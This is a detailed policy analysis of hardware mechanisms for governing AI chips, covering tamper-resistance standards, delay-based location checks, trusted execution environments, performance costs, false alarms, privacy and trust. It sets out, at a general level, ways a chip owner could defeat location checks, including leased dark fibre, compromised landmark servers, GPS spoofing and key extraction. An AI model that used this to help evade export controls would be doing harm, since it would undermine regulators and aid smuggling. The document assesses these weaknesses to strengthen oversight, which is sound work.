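Governments and banks have long had to decide whether to trust a device that an attacker might hold, and they have standards for it. FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or components that store keys and carry out encryption. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) covers eleven areas, including physical security and "non-invasive" security, meaning protection against attacks that don't open the device. It is now the version to specify, because certificates under its predecessor moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*

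The standard has four levels. According to Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, level 1 requires production-grade components, level 2 adds that tampering must leave evidence, and level 3 adds mechanisms that detect tampering and respond to it. AMD's *Physical Security* explains the upper levels in more detail. The response should erase unprotected secrets immediately, and level 3 also requires individually numbered tamper-evident seals, so that an attacker can't simply replace a broken one. At level 4, detection and response must cover the entire enclosure, and the module needs protection against deliberately induced faults.

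A FIPS level is more informative than a word like "secure", because a laboratory has tested the device against published requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices at the highest level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model.

The levels also don't transfer directly to AI chips. Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and small controllers, which need far less cooling than AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose a similar standard for AI hardware, with added requirements for high-performance chips. Erasing the keys in response to tampering is enough when the owner wants to keep them from a thief. But when the owner is the attacker and wants to run the chip without permission, the response must also disable the chip.

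Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, measures how much effort an attack takes. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points, so a high total means only a very capable attacker could carry it out. The table applies these factors to AI chips. Its last column covers Ansari's tiers and the classes of adversary that CNAS and IAPS use.

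| Factor | Question for an AI chip | In the policy studies' attacker categories? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long does the attack take to develop, and to repeat on one more chip? | Left out |
| Expertise | Could a technician do it, or does it need a team of specialists? | Implied |
| Knowledge | Are public documents enough, or does the attacker need confidential designs? | Left out |
| Access | How long can the attacker work undisturbed, and how many chips can they afford to ruin? | Possession assumed, without a time or a number |
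| Equipment | Do ordinary tools suffice, or does it take a chip laboratory? | Implied |

An evaluator who leaves out time cannot estimate m in the calculation above. Smart card evaluators deal with this by scoring an attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card. A scorecard for AI chips could do the same.

An assessment that leaves out how much attackers know about a design misses a conflict between tamper resistance and trust. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their tamper protection, which makes an attack harder to develop. Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG's design to be open so that rival governments can check it for backdoors. Publishing the design would improve its rating for trust, but it would also save an attacker some work. It is uncertain whether friendly experts who read it would find and fix enough flaws to make up for that.

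### Location and the speed of light

Physics provides part of the protection in delay-based location verification, because no budget can make a signal travel faster than light. A reply that arrives within 20 milliseconds of the request puts the chip within 3,000 kilometres if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 2,000 kilometres if it went through ordinary fibre. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by adding delay, but can make it seem closer only by finding a faster route, within the limit set by the speed of light.

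A regulator has to choose whether to calculate distance using the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum. An attacker with a radio or laser link could in principle beat the fibre speed, though converting the signal at each end would lose some of the time gained. No signal can beat the vacuum speed, but using it draws a larger circle, so the circle around an honest chip may include part of a forbidden country. After testing real network timings, IAPS suggests that this could happen in more than half of cases.

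Its case study of Japan and China shows how small the margin can be. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark server in Osaka. If the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. If it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is about 1,400 kilometres, which doesn't rule out Shanghai, roughly 1,370 kilometres from Osaka. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem because the travel time and the distance limits would be much smaller.

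If a dealer secretly moves the chip to Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the distance limit to 4,848 kilometres, so the regulator can no longer exclude China. To hide the move, the new owner would have to cut the time back to Tokyo's level. Better cables alone wouldn't be enough, because even a straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka would take about 6.8 milliseconds. The owner would need a nearly straight link through air or space with almost no delay from equipment.

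Adding delay doesn't help this owner either, as long as the regulator treats a slow reply as a failure to show that the chip is outside China. IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues both recommend this rule, though it means that honest owners with poor connections will sometimes have to prove their location by other means.

Added delay is more dangerous when the software estimates the chip's most likely position than when it sets an outer limit on the chip's distance. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, Gill and colleagues could shift an estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Some recent methods have a median error below 10 kilometres when there are plenty of well-placed servers. A scorecard shouldn't count that precision as security, because only the outer limit holds against an owner who manipulates the timing.

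The limit gives much less protection near a border. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk, in Poland, and light covers that distance in a third of a millisecond. Ordinary internet traffic takes longer because it follows indirect routes and waits in queues, but an owner can avoid most of that delay by leasing dark fibre, which is unused cable already in the ground. IAPS very roughly estimates that such a line between the two cities would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. One line could serve a whole data centre, so for 10,000 chips it would cost 78 cents to $11.70 per chip per month. At that price, the location check fails the cost test unless landmark servers are close enough to tell the two cities apart.

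The table compares timing with the two alternatives, using IAPS's figures.

| Method | Precision | How an owner could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 metres in good conditions | Broadcast false satellite signals; one demonstration cost about $200 |
| Cell towers and wifi | About 50 to 500 metres | Imitate or redirect the signals; one demonstration cost under $120 |
| Timed replies | About 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Add delay, lease a faster route, take over landmark servers or copy the chip's key |

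GPS is thousands of times more precise than timing-based location checks, but ordinary GPS signals carry no proof of origin. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas used false signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that newer satellite services with authenticated signals, such as one from Europe's Galileo, could supplement timing near borders. Data centres would need antennas, and perhaps a secure clock near each chip to stop an attacker from replaying old signals.

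Attackers can also target the landmark servers. In one study that IAPS describes, attackers who controlled a third of them could move the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Putting servers inside the restricted country would improve the measurements, but would place the servers within reach of that country's security services.

Location checks based on timing don't work while a chip is switched off or in transit, so the regulator knows only where and when the chip last responded. The chip could be on its way to a forbidden country, but it could also have failed, be in storage, or be in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A regulator can treat a long period without a response as grounds for an inspection. If the chip needed regular confirmation of its location to keep working, an owner who let it stop responding would lose the use of it, but that requires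 a licence or off-switch as well as a location check.

### Trusted execution environments in the owner's hands

A timed reply locates whichever device signs it. If an owner copies the private key out of a chip, a second device in a permitted country can answer in its place, and the speed-of-light limit on reply times won't reveal the substitution. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the whole method depends on owners being unable to read the keys. IAPS expects the H100's trusted execution environment to keep its key unreadable. The software version of FlexHEG and most near-term forms of attestation also rely on such environments.

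Trusted execution environments have a discouraging record under attack. Ansari lists a series of successful attacks on SGX, Intel's earlier version of the technology, and notes that suppliers generally don't expect these products to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This limitation matters more in chip governance, because the possible attacker owns the data center and so has physical access to the chips.

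In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered attestation keys from current Intel processors, and other secret keys from software that an AMD processor was meant to protect. They also showed that an attacker could use the Intel keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies partly on the server's main processor. They did not extract the key fused into the Nvidia chip, so the attack doesn't directly defeat a location check that uses only that key.

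A rating that relies on these environments can therefore stand if the attacker is a remote customer or an outside hacker. If the attacker owns the server, the rating should be lower than the environments' commercial success suggests. Any company can afford equipment at this price, so the attack is no longer limited to Ansari's upper tiers. The environments may also fail the evidence test, because an attacker can copy a key without damaging the machine.

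The damage also depends on how the regulator checks attestations. If the regulator accepts a signature from any genuine processor, someone with one stolen key might be able to fake attestations for many machines. A register that ties each key to one machine at one site would limit this, since the regulator would notice a key being used in two places. Sealing the server so that nobody can reach the processor and its memory unnoticed would help more, but only if somebody inspects the seal.

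### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that governments should accept tamper evidence as the standard for states, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries haven't diverted nuclear material. Waiting for a chip that no state can break could mean waiting indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne add that tamper-evident enclosures would probably be faster and simpler to build than tamper-responsive ones, because they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Numbered seals and continuous video already help protect nuclear material, and most data centres have cameras.

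Random sampling works best when cheating requires many chips, because inspectors then need to examine only a small sample. If an owner has tampered with 1% of the chips in a large data centre, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the owner has tampered with 10%, a sample of 29 gives the same chance. But if only one chip in a thousand has been altered, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including one. Sampling therefore suits rules about total computing power much better than rules that someone could break with a few chips.

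These figures hold only if inspectors recognise tampering whenever they see it. If they miss half the cases, the 95% falls to 78%. Petrie and Aarne say some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, and recommend several layers of protection. They also warn that a cheat could report altered chips as lost, so inspectors would have to count missing chips against the owner once losses exceeded the normal rate.

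They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections made secret violations riskier. It is a poor example, because the convention has no routine inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. If anything, its history supports the main objection to tamper evidence, that the evidence is useless until someone with the right to enter the building looks for it.

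In export control, this objection is often decisive. US officials may be able to visit a declared data centre in Malaysia, but they can't visit the Chinese warehouse to which a smuggler has moved its chips, so they couldn't see that a seal there had been broken. They might notice that chips were missing from the declared site, but they could establish that without seals, through an ordinary inspection with a list of serial numbers.

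One partial answer is an enclosure that officials can check remotely for tampering. The chip would derive its secret key by measuring tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure (engineers call this a physically unclonable function). Opening the enclosure would change the measurements and destroy the key, so the chip could no longer sign valid reports. This needs no battery, at least while the chip is off. But an owner who wants to compute in secret can do without signed reports, unless the chip also needs the key to run. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the chip's firmware with the key, but they note that an attacker who obtained the firmware once, perhaps from a disloyal employee, could revive every chip.

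If an owner doesn't mind being caught, the remaining option is a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the chip. It might apply a destructive voltage or trigger irreversible connections built into the circuits. The sensors would need power at all times, including during shipment, or an attacker could wait until they were off. Even then, Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. They could not estimate the cost for each additional device, which a government would need to know to judge whether a state could defeat the enclosures across a whole data centre.

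## Judging performance loss and added cost

A scorecard that counts only one of a mechanism's costs can make the mechanism look cheaper than it is. An embedded off-switch might take up half a per cent of a chip, and a location check might cost $10 per chip, but neither figure includes the working time an owner loses when the mechanism malfunctions. A single "cost" column also doesn't show who pays, and a government that requires a mechanism usually pays only a small part of the cost.

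### Six costs and who pays them

| Cost | How it arises | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Chip area | Security circuits take up silicon that could do other work | Chipmaker |
| Lost speed | Encryption or checking slows permitted work | The chip's owner, and customers who rent it |
| Design and testing | Engineers add the function, test it, and repeat some of the work for each new chip | Chipmaker, or taxpayers if a government funds the research |
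| Running the system | Somebody operates servers, signs licences or employs inspectors | Regulator or chipmaker, depending on the rules |
| Compliance work | Staff keep records, host inspectors and explain anomalies | Exporter and data-centre owner |
| False alarms | A faulty sensor, late licence or slow network stops a chip or starts an investigation | The owner, and whoever investigates |

A chipmaker can raise prices to recover what it spends on a mechanism, though this is harder if buyers can get a comparable chip without it. The table leaves out two costs that depend on other criteria: sales lost because buyers distrust a mechanism (trust) and the cost of waiting for new hardware (time to deployment).

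The costs also grow in different ways. If fifty engineers work on a mechanism for two years at $300,000 each per year, the total is $30 million. That is $300 per chip if the company sells 100,000 chips with the mechanism, but $30 if it sells a million. Extra chip area costs about the same per chip, however many the company makes. Lost speed costs the owner more the longer the chip runs.

Costs are easier to compare as shares of the chip's price. For a $30,000 chip, the rough thresholds that Petrie and Aarne suggest for a significant burden would be $300 to $600 in typical circumstances, $1,500 if regulation requires the mechanism, and $6,000 if it has high-level backing.

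### Chip area

Petrie sets a ceiling of 40,000 transistors for each security block in the embedded off-switch. Ten thousand blocks of that size contain 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would make up 0.5% of the total. If the bare processor cost $300 to make (a figure assumed for illustration), the extra silicon would cost about $1.50.

According to Ansari, the circuit that verifies a licence's signature needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per basic gate, it would use about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors the ceiling allows. That leaves about 4,000 for the usage counter, the control logic and the random-number generator, which needs only about 70.

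Defences against physical attack would also take up room on the chip, which is why Ansari objects that space is tight. They include detectors for voltage disturbances, cryptographic circuits that take the same time whatever data they handle, and masking, which mixes random values into a calculation so that the chip's power use reveals less about it. The last two mainly protect secret keys, which a block that only verifies signatures doesn't need because it can use a public key. The detectors are probably more important here, because an attacker could try to make the block accept a bad licence by disturbing its voltage.

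Even if the objection is right, the off-switch might still use only a small share of the chip's transistors. If protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of the transistors. A designer could cut this to 0.45% by using 3,000 of the larger blocks, but an attacker would then need to disable fewer blocks.

The share of transistors is only an approximate guide to cost. Memory cells usually fit more tightly than logic, so security blocks may take up a larger share of the chip's area than of its transistors. Leading AI chips are also close to the largest size that chipmaking machines can print in one piece. A designer who can't enlarge the chip has to remove something else, perhaps computing circuits, in which case the security blocks slow the chip as well as taking up area.

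Defects could matter more than area. Each block controls an operation the chip needs, so one defective block can ruin an otherwise good chip. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of being defective, about 1% of chips would have at least one bad block. Spare blocks or a repair procedure could reduce the loss, but engineers would have to ensure that an attacker couldn't use them to switch blocks off. Petrie says that chip designers routinely add ready-made circuits from outside suppliers, which makes a low design cost plausible. However, connecting thousands of blocks to essential logic and testing every connection takes more work than adding one self-contained component.

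### Lost speed

Confidential computing is the commercial term for running work inside a trusted execution environment. In Nvidia's version, the chip encrypts the data it exchanges with the server's main processor and, in systems with several chips, with the other chips. The slowdown from confidential computing is a reasonable first estimate for the software version of FlexHEG and for attestation of what a chip has computed. A location check needs only an occasional signature, so it should barely slow the chip unless the chip has to stay in confidential mode the whole time to protect its key.

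Researchers have measured the slowdown on Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, and on its successor, Blackwell. The chip's own arithmetic hardly slows down. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that earlier Hopper studies found arithmetic speed within a few per cent of normal. In the paper's own tests on a Blackwell B300, large matrix multiplications ran within about 0.2% of normal speed.

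The loss comes from moving data on and off the chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Zhu and colleagues, who identified transfers between the main processor and the GPU (the AI chip) as an important source of delay. It also cites Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, who found that a chip swapped models faster and processed more requests in a batch in ordinary mode than in confidential mode. The study runs two language models on a single H100 and examines how much spare capacity an operator should reserve. In practice, an owner pays for the loss by buying or renting extra chips to serve the same number of customers.

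The most detailed Blackwell figures come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran the same workloads on the same server, with up to eight B200 chips, and changed only whether the confidential protections were on. The table shows their results alongside those of *The Serialized Bridge*.

| Hardware | Work | Speed lost | Source |
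|---|---|---|---|
| One B200, unmodified software | Running a language model | 35 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, adapted software | Running a language model | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, adapted software | Running a large language model | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, adapted software | Running the same large model | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training a model | 10 to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
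| RTX Pro 6000 | Running a language model | About 10% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| B300 | Running a language model | About 26% | *The Serialized Bridge* |

The gap between the first two rows is mostly due to software. The server's main processor sends the AI chip a stream of small instructions, and in confidential mode each one passes through an encrypted channel. In a simplified test, sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Each step in producing text can need many instructions. In another test, with about 181 per step, the protections raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single package, the protections raised the time only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

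This kind of fix recovers lost speed, but it takes software engineering work. Confidential mode makes that work harder because it disables some of the tools engineers use to find slow code, since those tools could leak protected data. But Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use, and the protections took up only 700 megabytes of the chip's memory of about 183 gigabytes.

Better packaging of instructions can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10 to 13% performance loss to that encrypted traffic. On a $30,000 chip, that loss is equivalent to $3,000 to $3,900 of hardware. It would exceed Petrie and Aarne's threshold for a mechanism required by regulation, but not their threshold for one with high-level backing. The 3% loss for running a model on eight chips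 is equivalent to $900 per chip.

*The Serialized Bridge* reports worse results for ordinary set-ups. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. The paper's explanation is that the B300 speeds up everything except the protected path for data. For example, if that path adds one millisecond to each step, a step of nine milliseconds becomes ten and the chip loses 10% of its speed. On a chip that needs only three milliseconds, the same delay reduces speed by 25%. The paper describes this as a penalty that grows across hardware generations, but both chips are Blackwell models, so the comparison only shows that the penalty is larger on a faster chip. If Nvidia doesn't speed up the protected path along with the rest of the chip, later generations may well lose more.

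Both the 3% and the 26% could therefore be correct, and a scorecard should give the chip, workload and software behind any figure it uses. It would be sensible to include the loss with unmodified software as well as the best result, since not every owner will have engineers to adapt the software. The lowest figures also need confirmation from outside the industry, because Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and the other report of low single-digit losses they cite is Nvidia's. They also describe how easily a test can mislead. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because previous programs had left the chip in a bad state.

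These measurements show that confidential computing now supports work spread over several GPUs within a single server. Asad and Grunseid used it on eight B200s, and *The Serialized Bridge* reports that a customer using it on a B300 system can now have a group of linked chips. Some of the policy literature is out of date on this point. Ansari, citing Petrie and colleagues, wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support work across several GPUs, and concluded that it suited limited tasks on one chip.

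Ansari's wider concern still applies, because training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands of chips in many servers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they consider structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. They also left out attestation and start-up time. A scorecard can now include a measured loss of 10 to 13% for training on eight chips, but applying that figure to a whole cluster would be a mistake.

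### Passing all traffic through a guarantee processor

As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published work on how much an AI chip would slow down if a guarantee processor handled all its traffic. Later measurements of confidential computing are relevant because they also involve a chip whose traffic must pass through a protected channel, but they do not test a guarantee processor.

Existing network cards suggest that encryption alone needn't be slow. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card has built-in encryption hardware and can process up to 100 gigabytes per second, which is fast enough for much of the traffic that leaves a server. The H100's links to neighbouring chips carry up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a guarantee processor that also handled those links would need several times the card's capacity.

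The B200 tests show how a checkpoint with too little capacity can slow data transfers. Data passing between the main processor and each AI chip had to go through encryption that used about one processor core at a time, which limited transfers to roughly 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid found that going from one thread (a parallel stream of work) to sixteen cut the speed of transfers to the chip from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second. A purpose-built guarantee processor could have many encryption circuits working in parallel, but it would also have to check the data against the agreed rules, and the extra circuits would add area and heat inside an enclosure that is already hard to cool.

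A designer could reduce the overhead by putting the checks in the network card, but the checks would then miss whatever the chips exchange inside the server. Petrie and Aarne note that the card sits at a natural boundary between the server and the network, and that Amazon already uses its own cards for security in this way. Until somebody builds a prototype and measures it on a training run, FlexHEG's performance loss is better rated "unknown" than "low".

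### What $10 per chip pays for

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software system for delay-based location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A total of $1 million is $10 per chip if the system covers 100,000 chips. Because most of the cost doesn't depend on the number of chips, the cost per chip would be about $100 for 10,000 chips and $1 for a million.

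The estimate is plausible for a modest network of landmark servers, and Ansari reports that it assumes "several dozen". If there were fifty and the money had to last four years, each server would have $5,000 a year. That should pay for a rented machine in a commercial data centre but not for much physical security, which matters because an attacker who takes over enough landmark servers can falsify a chip's position.

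A budget of $250,000 a year would also leave little for staff to follow up the results. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 chips fail a check each year for innocent reasons, such as a repair or a slow connection. If each of the 1,000 cases takes the owner and the regulator two hours each, at $100 an hour, the follow-up costs $400,000 a year, which is more than the servers cost. The figure could be much lower, because a network fault at one site might affect thousands of chips and need only one explanation. It could be higher if any cases needed a visit.

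Some of the engineering may already exist. In December 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to the news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling. A tool for willing customers doesn't have to resist an owner who falsifies reports, so making it secure against one would take further design and testing.

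### Inspections and the CSET comparison

Following chips in person is an old and expensive method. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how employees used to watch a production run, travel with the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. Inspecting a data centre takes less work because inspectors can check a sample, but it still requires trained staff and travel.

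The cost per chip depends mainly on the size of the site. If a visit costs $20,000 in salaries and travel (again an assumption), that is $2 per chip in a data centre with 10,000 chips and $200 per chip in one with 100. This makes inspections expensive for export enforcement if smugglers use small companies with small orders. The owner also has to prepare lists and escort the inspectors, and may have to stop some machines so that the inspectors can read serial numbers.

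In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison of ways to verify where chips are. They judged the two best methods to be physical inspections and "ping-based" verification, which times a chip's replies. An accompanying cost-benefit analysis found the ping-based method more cost-effective. CSET recommends combining it with a few inspections.

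CSET's summary gives this ranking without dollar figures or the assumptions behind them, so readers can't use it to confirm the IAPS estimate. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the signal-based method was the cheapest. That is a slightly different claim, because a more expensive method can still be more cost-effective if it detects enough additional smuggling. Sworn statements from companies might well be cheaper than either method, but they give officials little independent evidence.

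The assumed figures above give the same ranking. At $250,000 a year, the servers cost as much as 12 or 13 visits. If the chips are spread over 200 sites, visiting each one once a year would cost $4 million, and officials would know where the chips were only on the day of the visit. Timing would still be cheaper if one site in twenty produced an alert that required a visit, since the ten visits would add $200,000. If half the sites produced such alerts, the visits would cost $2 million a year and make up most of the system's cost. The cost of CSET's recommended combination therefore depends on how often the timing check is conclusive.

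Judging a method's cost also depends on what the method can detect. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* reports CSET's view that timing could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to about 20 kilometres, even in the best conditions. A timing check might therefore miss a move between two data centres in the same region, whereas inspectors could notice that a chip was missing from a declared site. Timing also can't show which customer is using a chip. Even if it costs little per chip, it provides information only about chips that are switched on and connected.

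A location-check system could cost little compared with the value of the servers it might help trace. On 1 October 2026 the US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, El Español reports. A $1 million system would cost about a third of one per cent of the alleged shipment's value. But the value of the servers isn't the same as the harm to national security, and a location check could have exposed this shipment only if the chips had the function and were online.

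### False alarms

A false alarm from a location check may take no more than an email to resolve. A false alarm is much more disruptive if the mechanism stops the chip, as a tamper sensor might. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster with about 1,000 false alarms a year, if each one interrupted the whole cluster for half an hour, the cluster would lose 500 hours, or 5.7% of the year.

If the response permanently disabled the chip, the same false-alarm rate would destroy $30 million worth of chips a year, at $30,000 each. That averages $3,000 per chip in the cluster per year, several hundred times the $10 for location checks. Keeping the annual loss to 1% of the chip's price would require sensors that raise only one false alarm per hundred years of use. A far higher rate could be acceptable for an enclosure that only records possible tampering, though inspectors would have to examine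 more harmless cases.

Licences can stop chips even when no sensor is involved. If each licence lasts 30 days and they expire on different dates, a one-day failure at the licensing office could stop about one chip in thirty. Owners could avoid this by renewing a week early. Longer licences would also make stoppages rarer, but would let a smuggled chip run longer before its licence expired. The regulator chooses the licence length, but the owner loses computing time if it is too short, so a scorecard needs to state the assumed length alongside the lost computing time.

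### The industry's objections

Companies' objections have mostly concerned the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require a way to locate exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. This is partly an argument about cost, because a company that has to meet an untested requirement can't predict how much engineering it will need and may have to pay for a system that later fails.

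Nvidia may be less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could comply. He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Even if his account is accurate, it does not establish what compliance would cost or how many false alarms the resulting system would produce.

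Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that the proposed tracking system poorly fits the complicated way companies build, deploy and move chips. If that is right, legitimate firms would bear much of the cost. Servers are probably the smallest expense. Honest owners also have to answer queries that smugglers may ignore. The bill would also make chipmakers report suspected diversions, so they would have to employ people to decide what counts as suspicious. Still, these costs would be lower for a location check that leaves the chip running than for a licence or tamper sensor that can stop it.

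Nvidia has also questioned whether there is enough smuggling to justify any cost. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and contrasts this with vendors openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen. By October 2026, Infobae reports, the company was describing the diversion found by authorities and journalists as insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. This argument is more defensible because it is about the amount of smuggling and no longer denies that there is any. It is also hard to test, because most of the evidence comes from cases that investigators happened to uncover, and location checks are one of the few ways to find out how many they missed.

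## Judging privacy exposure and whom each party must trust

Each mechanism reveals something about the chip's owner to an outsider, gives an outsider some power over the chip, or does both. A foreign buyer may mind this more than the roughly $10 a location check might cost. A privacy rating covers the information revealed, and a trust rating covers the people who could misuse the mechanism or let somebody else evade it.

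### Following the data

An assessor can rate privacy by asking what data leaves the chip, how precise it is, who receives it, how long they keep it, and what they could infer from it. The table lists the answers for three mechanisms, assuming each works as intended.

| Question | Delay-based location check | Workload attestation | Compute metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves? | Chip identity, signed reply, timing, network address | Signed fingerprints of code or models, or just a pass | Signed count of operations |
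| How precise? | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | From one yes or no to an exact match with a file | From hourly totals to one total per training run |
| Who receives it? | Landmark operator; the regulator if something looks wrong | Auditor, customer or treaty partner | Regulator or treaty body |
| How long do they need it? | Until the next check, or longer after a failure | As long as the claim matters, perhaps the model's lifetime | Until they have checked the developer's report |
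| What could they infer? | Size of the fleet, moves and downtime | Which software runs, and who else runs it | Size and timing of training runs |

Reply times reveal little on their own. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of an American AI safety organisation, says they can locate a chip to within about 50 miles, which leaves an area of some 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Wales. But a landmark server also receives the network address a reply comes from, which may identify the operator, and the chipmaker can match the chip's identity to a sales record. After a year, somebody with the reply times, network addresses and sales records could estimate how many chips a customer runs in each region, when it moves them and how long they stay switched off.

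A cloud company might not mind much if its chips' locations were exposed, but an army probably would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US group that opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that American and allied governments use the same chips, so a flaw in the location system could expose their sites too. Sensitive sites might be able to avoid the timing check because, according to the Action Fund, the bill also accepts on-site audits or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips.

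Deleting data would limit the damage from a breach. An operator that checks a chip every hour collects 8,760 results a year, but a regulator would rarely need more than the latest pass and a list of failures. Deletion would also leave an auditor with less evidence for checking the operator.

The rating also depends on what else the software sends. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses an agent that tracks each chip's power, temperature, utilisation and memory, along with the server's network use, according to Nvidia's documentation (2026). Classifiers can recognise AI training from such signals, at least when the user isn't disguising it, so whoever receives this data could probably tell when a customer is training a model. The Action Fund accepts that power patterns could reveal training schedules, but argues that a location adds little to what Nvidia already collects. That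 is a fair point about customers who chose the monitoring, but it is weaker for those who have no choice. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool. The purpose is to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips a provider has and where they are, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. An assessor would need to find out whether the auditors also see the performance data.

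Workload attestation usually reports a hash, a short string computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash, but the same file always gives the same hash. A verifier could therefore hash a published model to check whether a customer was running it, or notice that two supposedly unrelated companies ran identical code. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this matching until the customer reveals the number.

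The privacy exposure from compute metering depends mostly on the reporting interval. If 10,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations per second, they take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Hourly totals would show when the run started, stopped for repairs and finished, which would help a rival guess the release date of the next model. A signed statement that the run stayed below the threshold would disclose almost nothing beyond what the regulator needs to know.

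FlexHEG is supposed to produce statements of this kind, but the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe needs access to the chip's workload data to do so. FlexHEG therefore protects privacy only if nobody has hidden a second channel in the processor, so its privacy rating depends on its trust rating.

### Who could defeat or abuse a mechanism

A trust assessment begins by listing everyone whose dishonesty or failure would matter, except the chip's owner, who is covered under tamper resistance. Most of those listed have one of six roles: chip designer, foundry (the factory that makes the chip), firmware signer, landmark operator, licence issuer or inspector. They can defeat the mechanism by letting a cheating owner evade it, or abuse it by turning it against an honest owner. For each one, the assessor asks whether another party could check their work, and whether it could do so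 early enough to prevent harm.

One organisation may have several roles. Nvidia designs its chips and signs their firmware, and it runs the attestation service that Fleet Intelligence relies on. Before the location feature was released, TRT World reported that it times replies to servers that Nvidia also runs. If Nvidia made a mistake or ignored a suspicious result, an inspector might be the only outsider able to notice. Nvidia also has mixed incentives, because reporting a customer could cost it sales and failing to report one could bring penalties. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

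A second network of landmark servers, run by a different organization, could expose false reports from the main network. It couldn't detect a key copied from a chip, because both networks would accept the key's signature. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that a global network would need 100 to 500 servers and cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At that rate of $25,000 per server, a second network of forty servers would cost about $1 million a year.

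### A licence from one government

Suppose that in an offline licensing scheme, the US Department of Commerce signs the licences and Nvidia's chips check them. The landmark operator has no role unless a licence depends on location. Each of the other five parties could do some damage.

| Party | How it could defeat the scheme | How it could abuse it | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Leave a hidden way round the licence check | Hide a way to stop the chip | Only with access to the confidential design |
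| Foundry | Alter the circuits that check licences | Add a circuit that stops the chip | Partly, by imaging sample chips and comparing them with the design |
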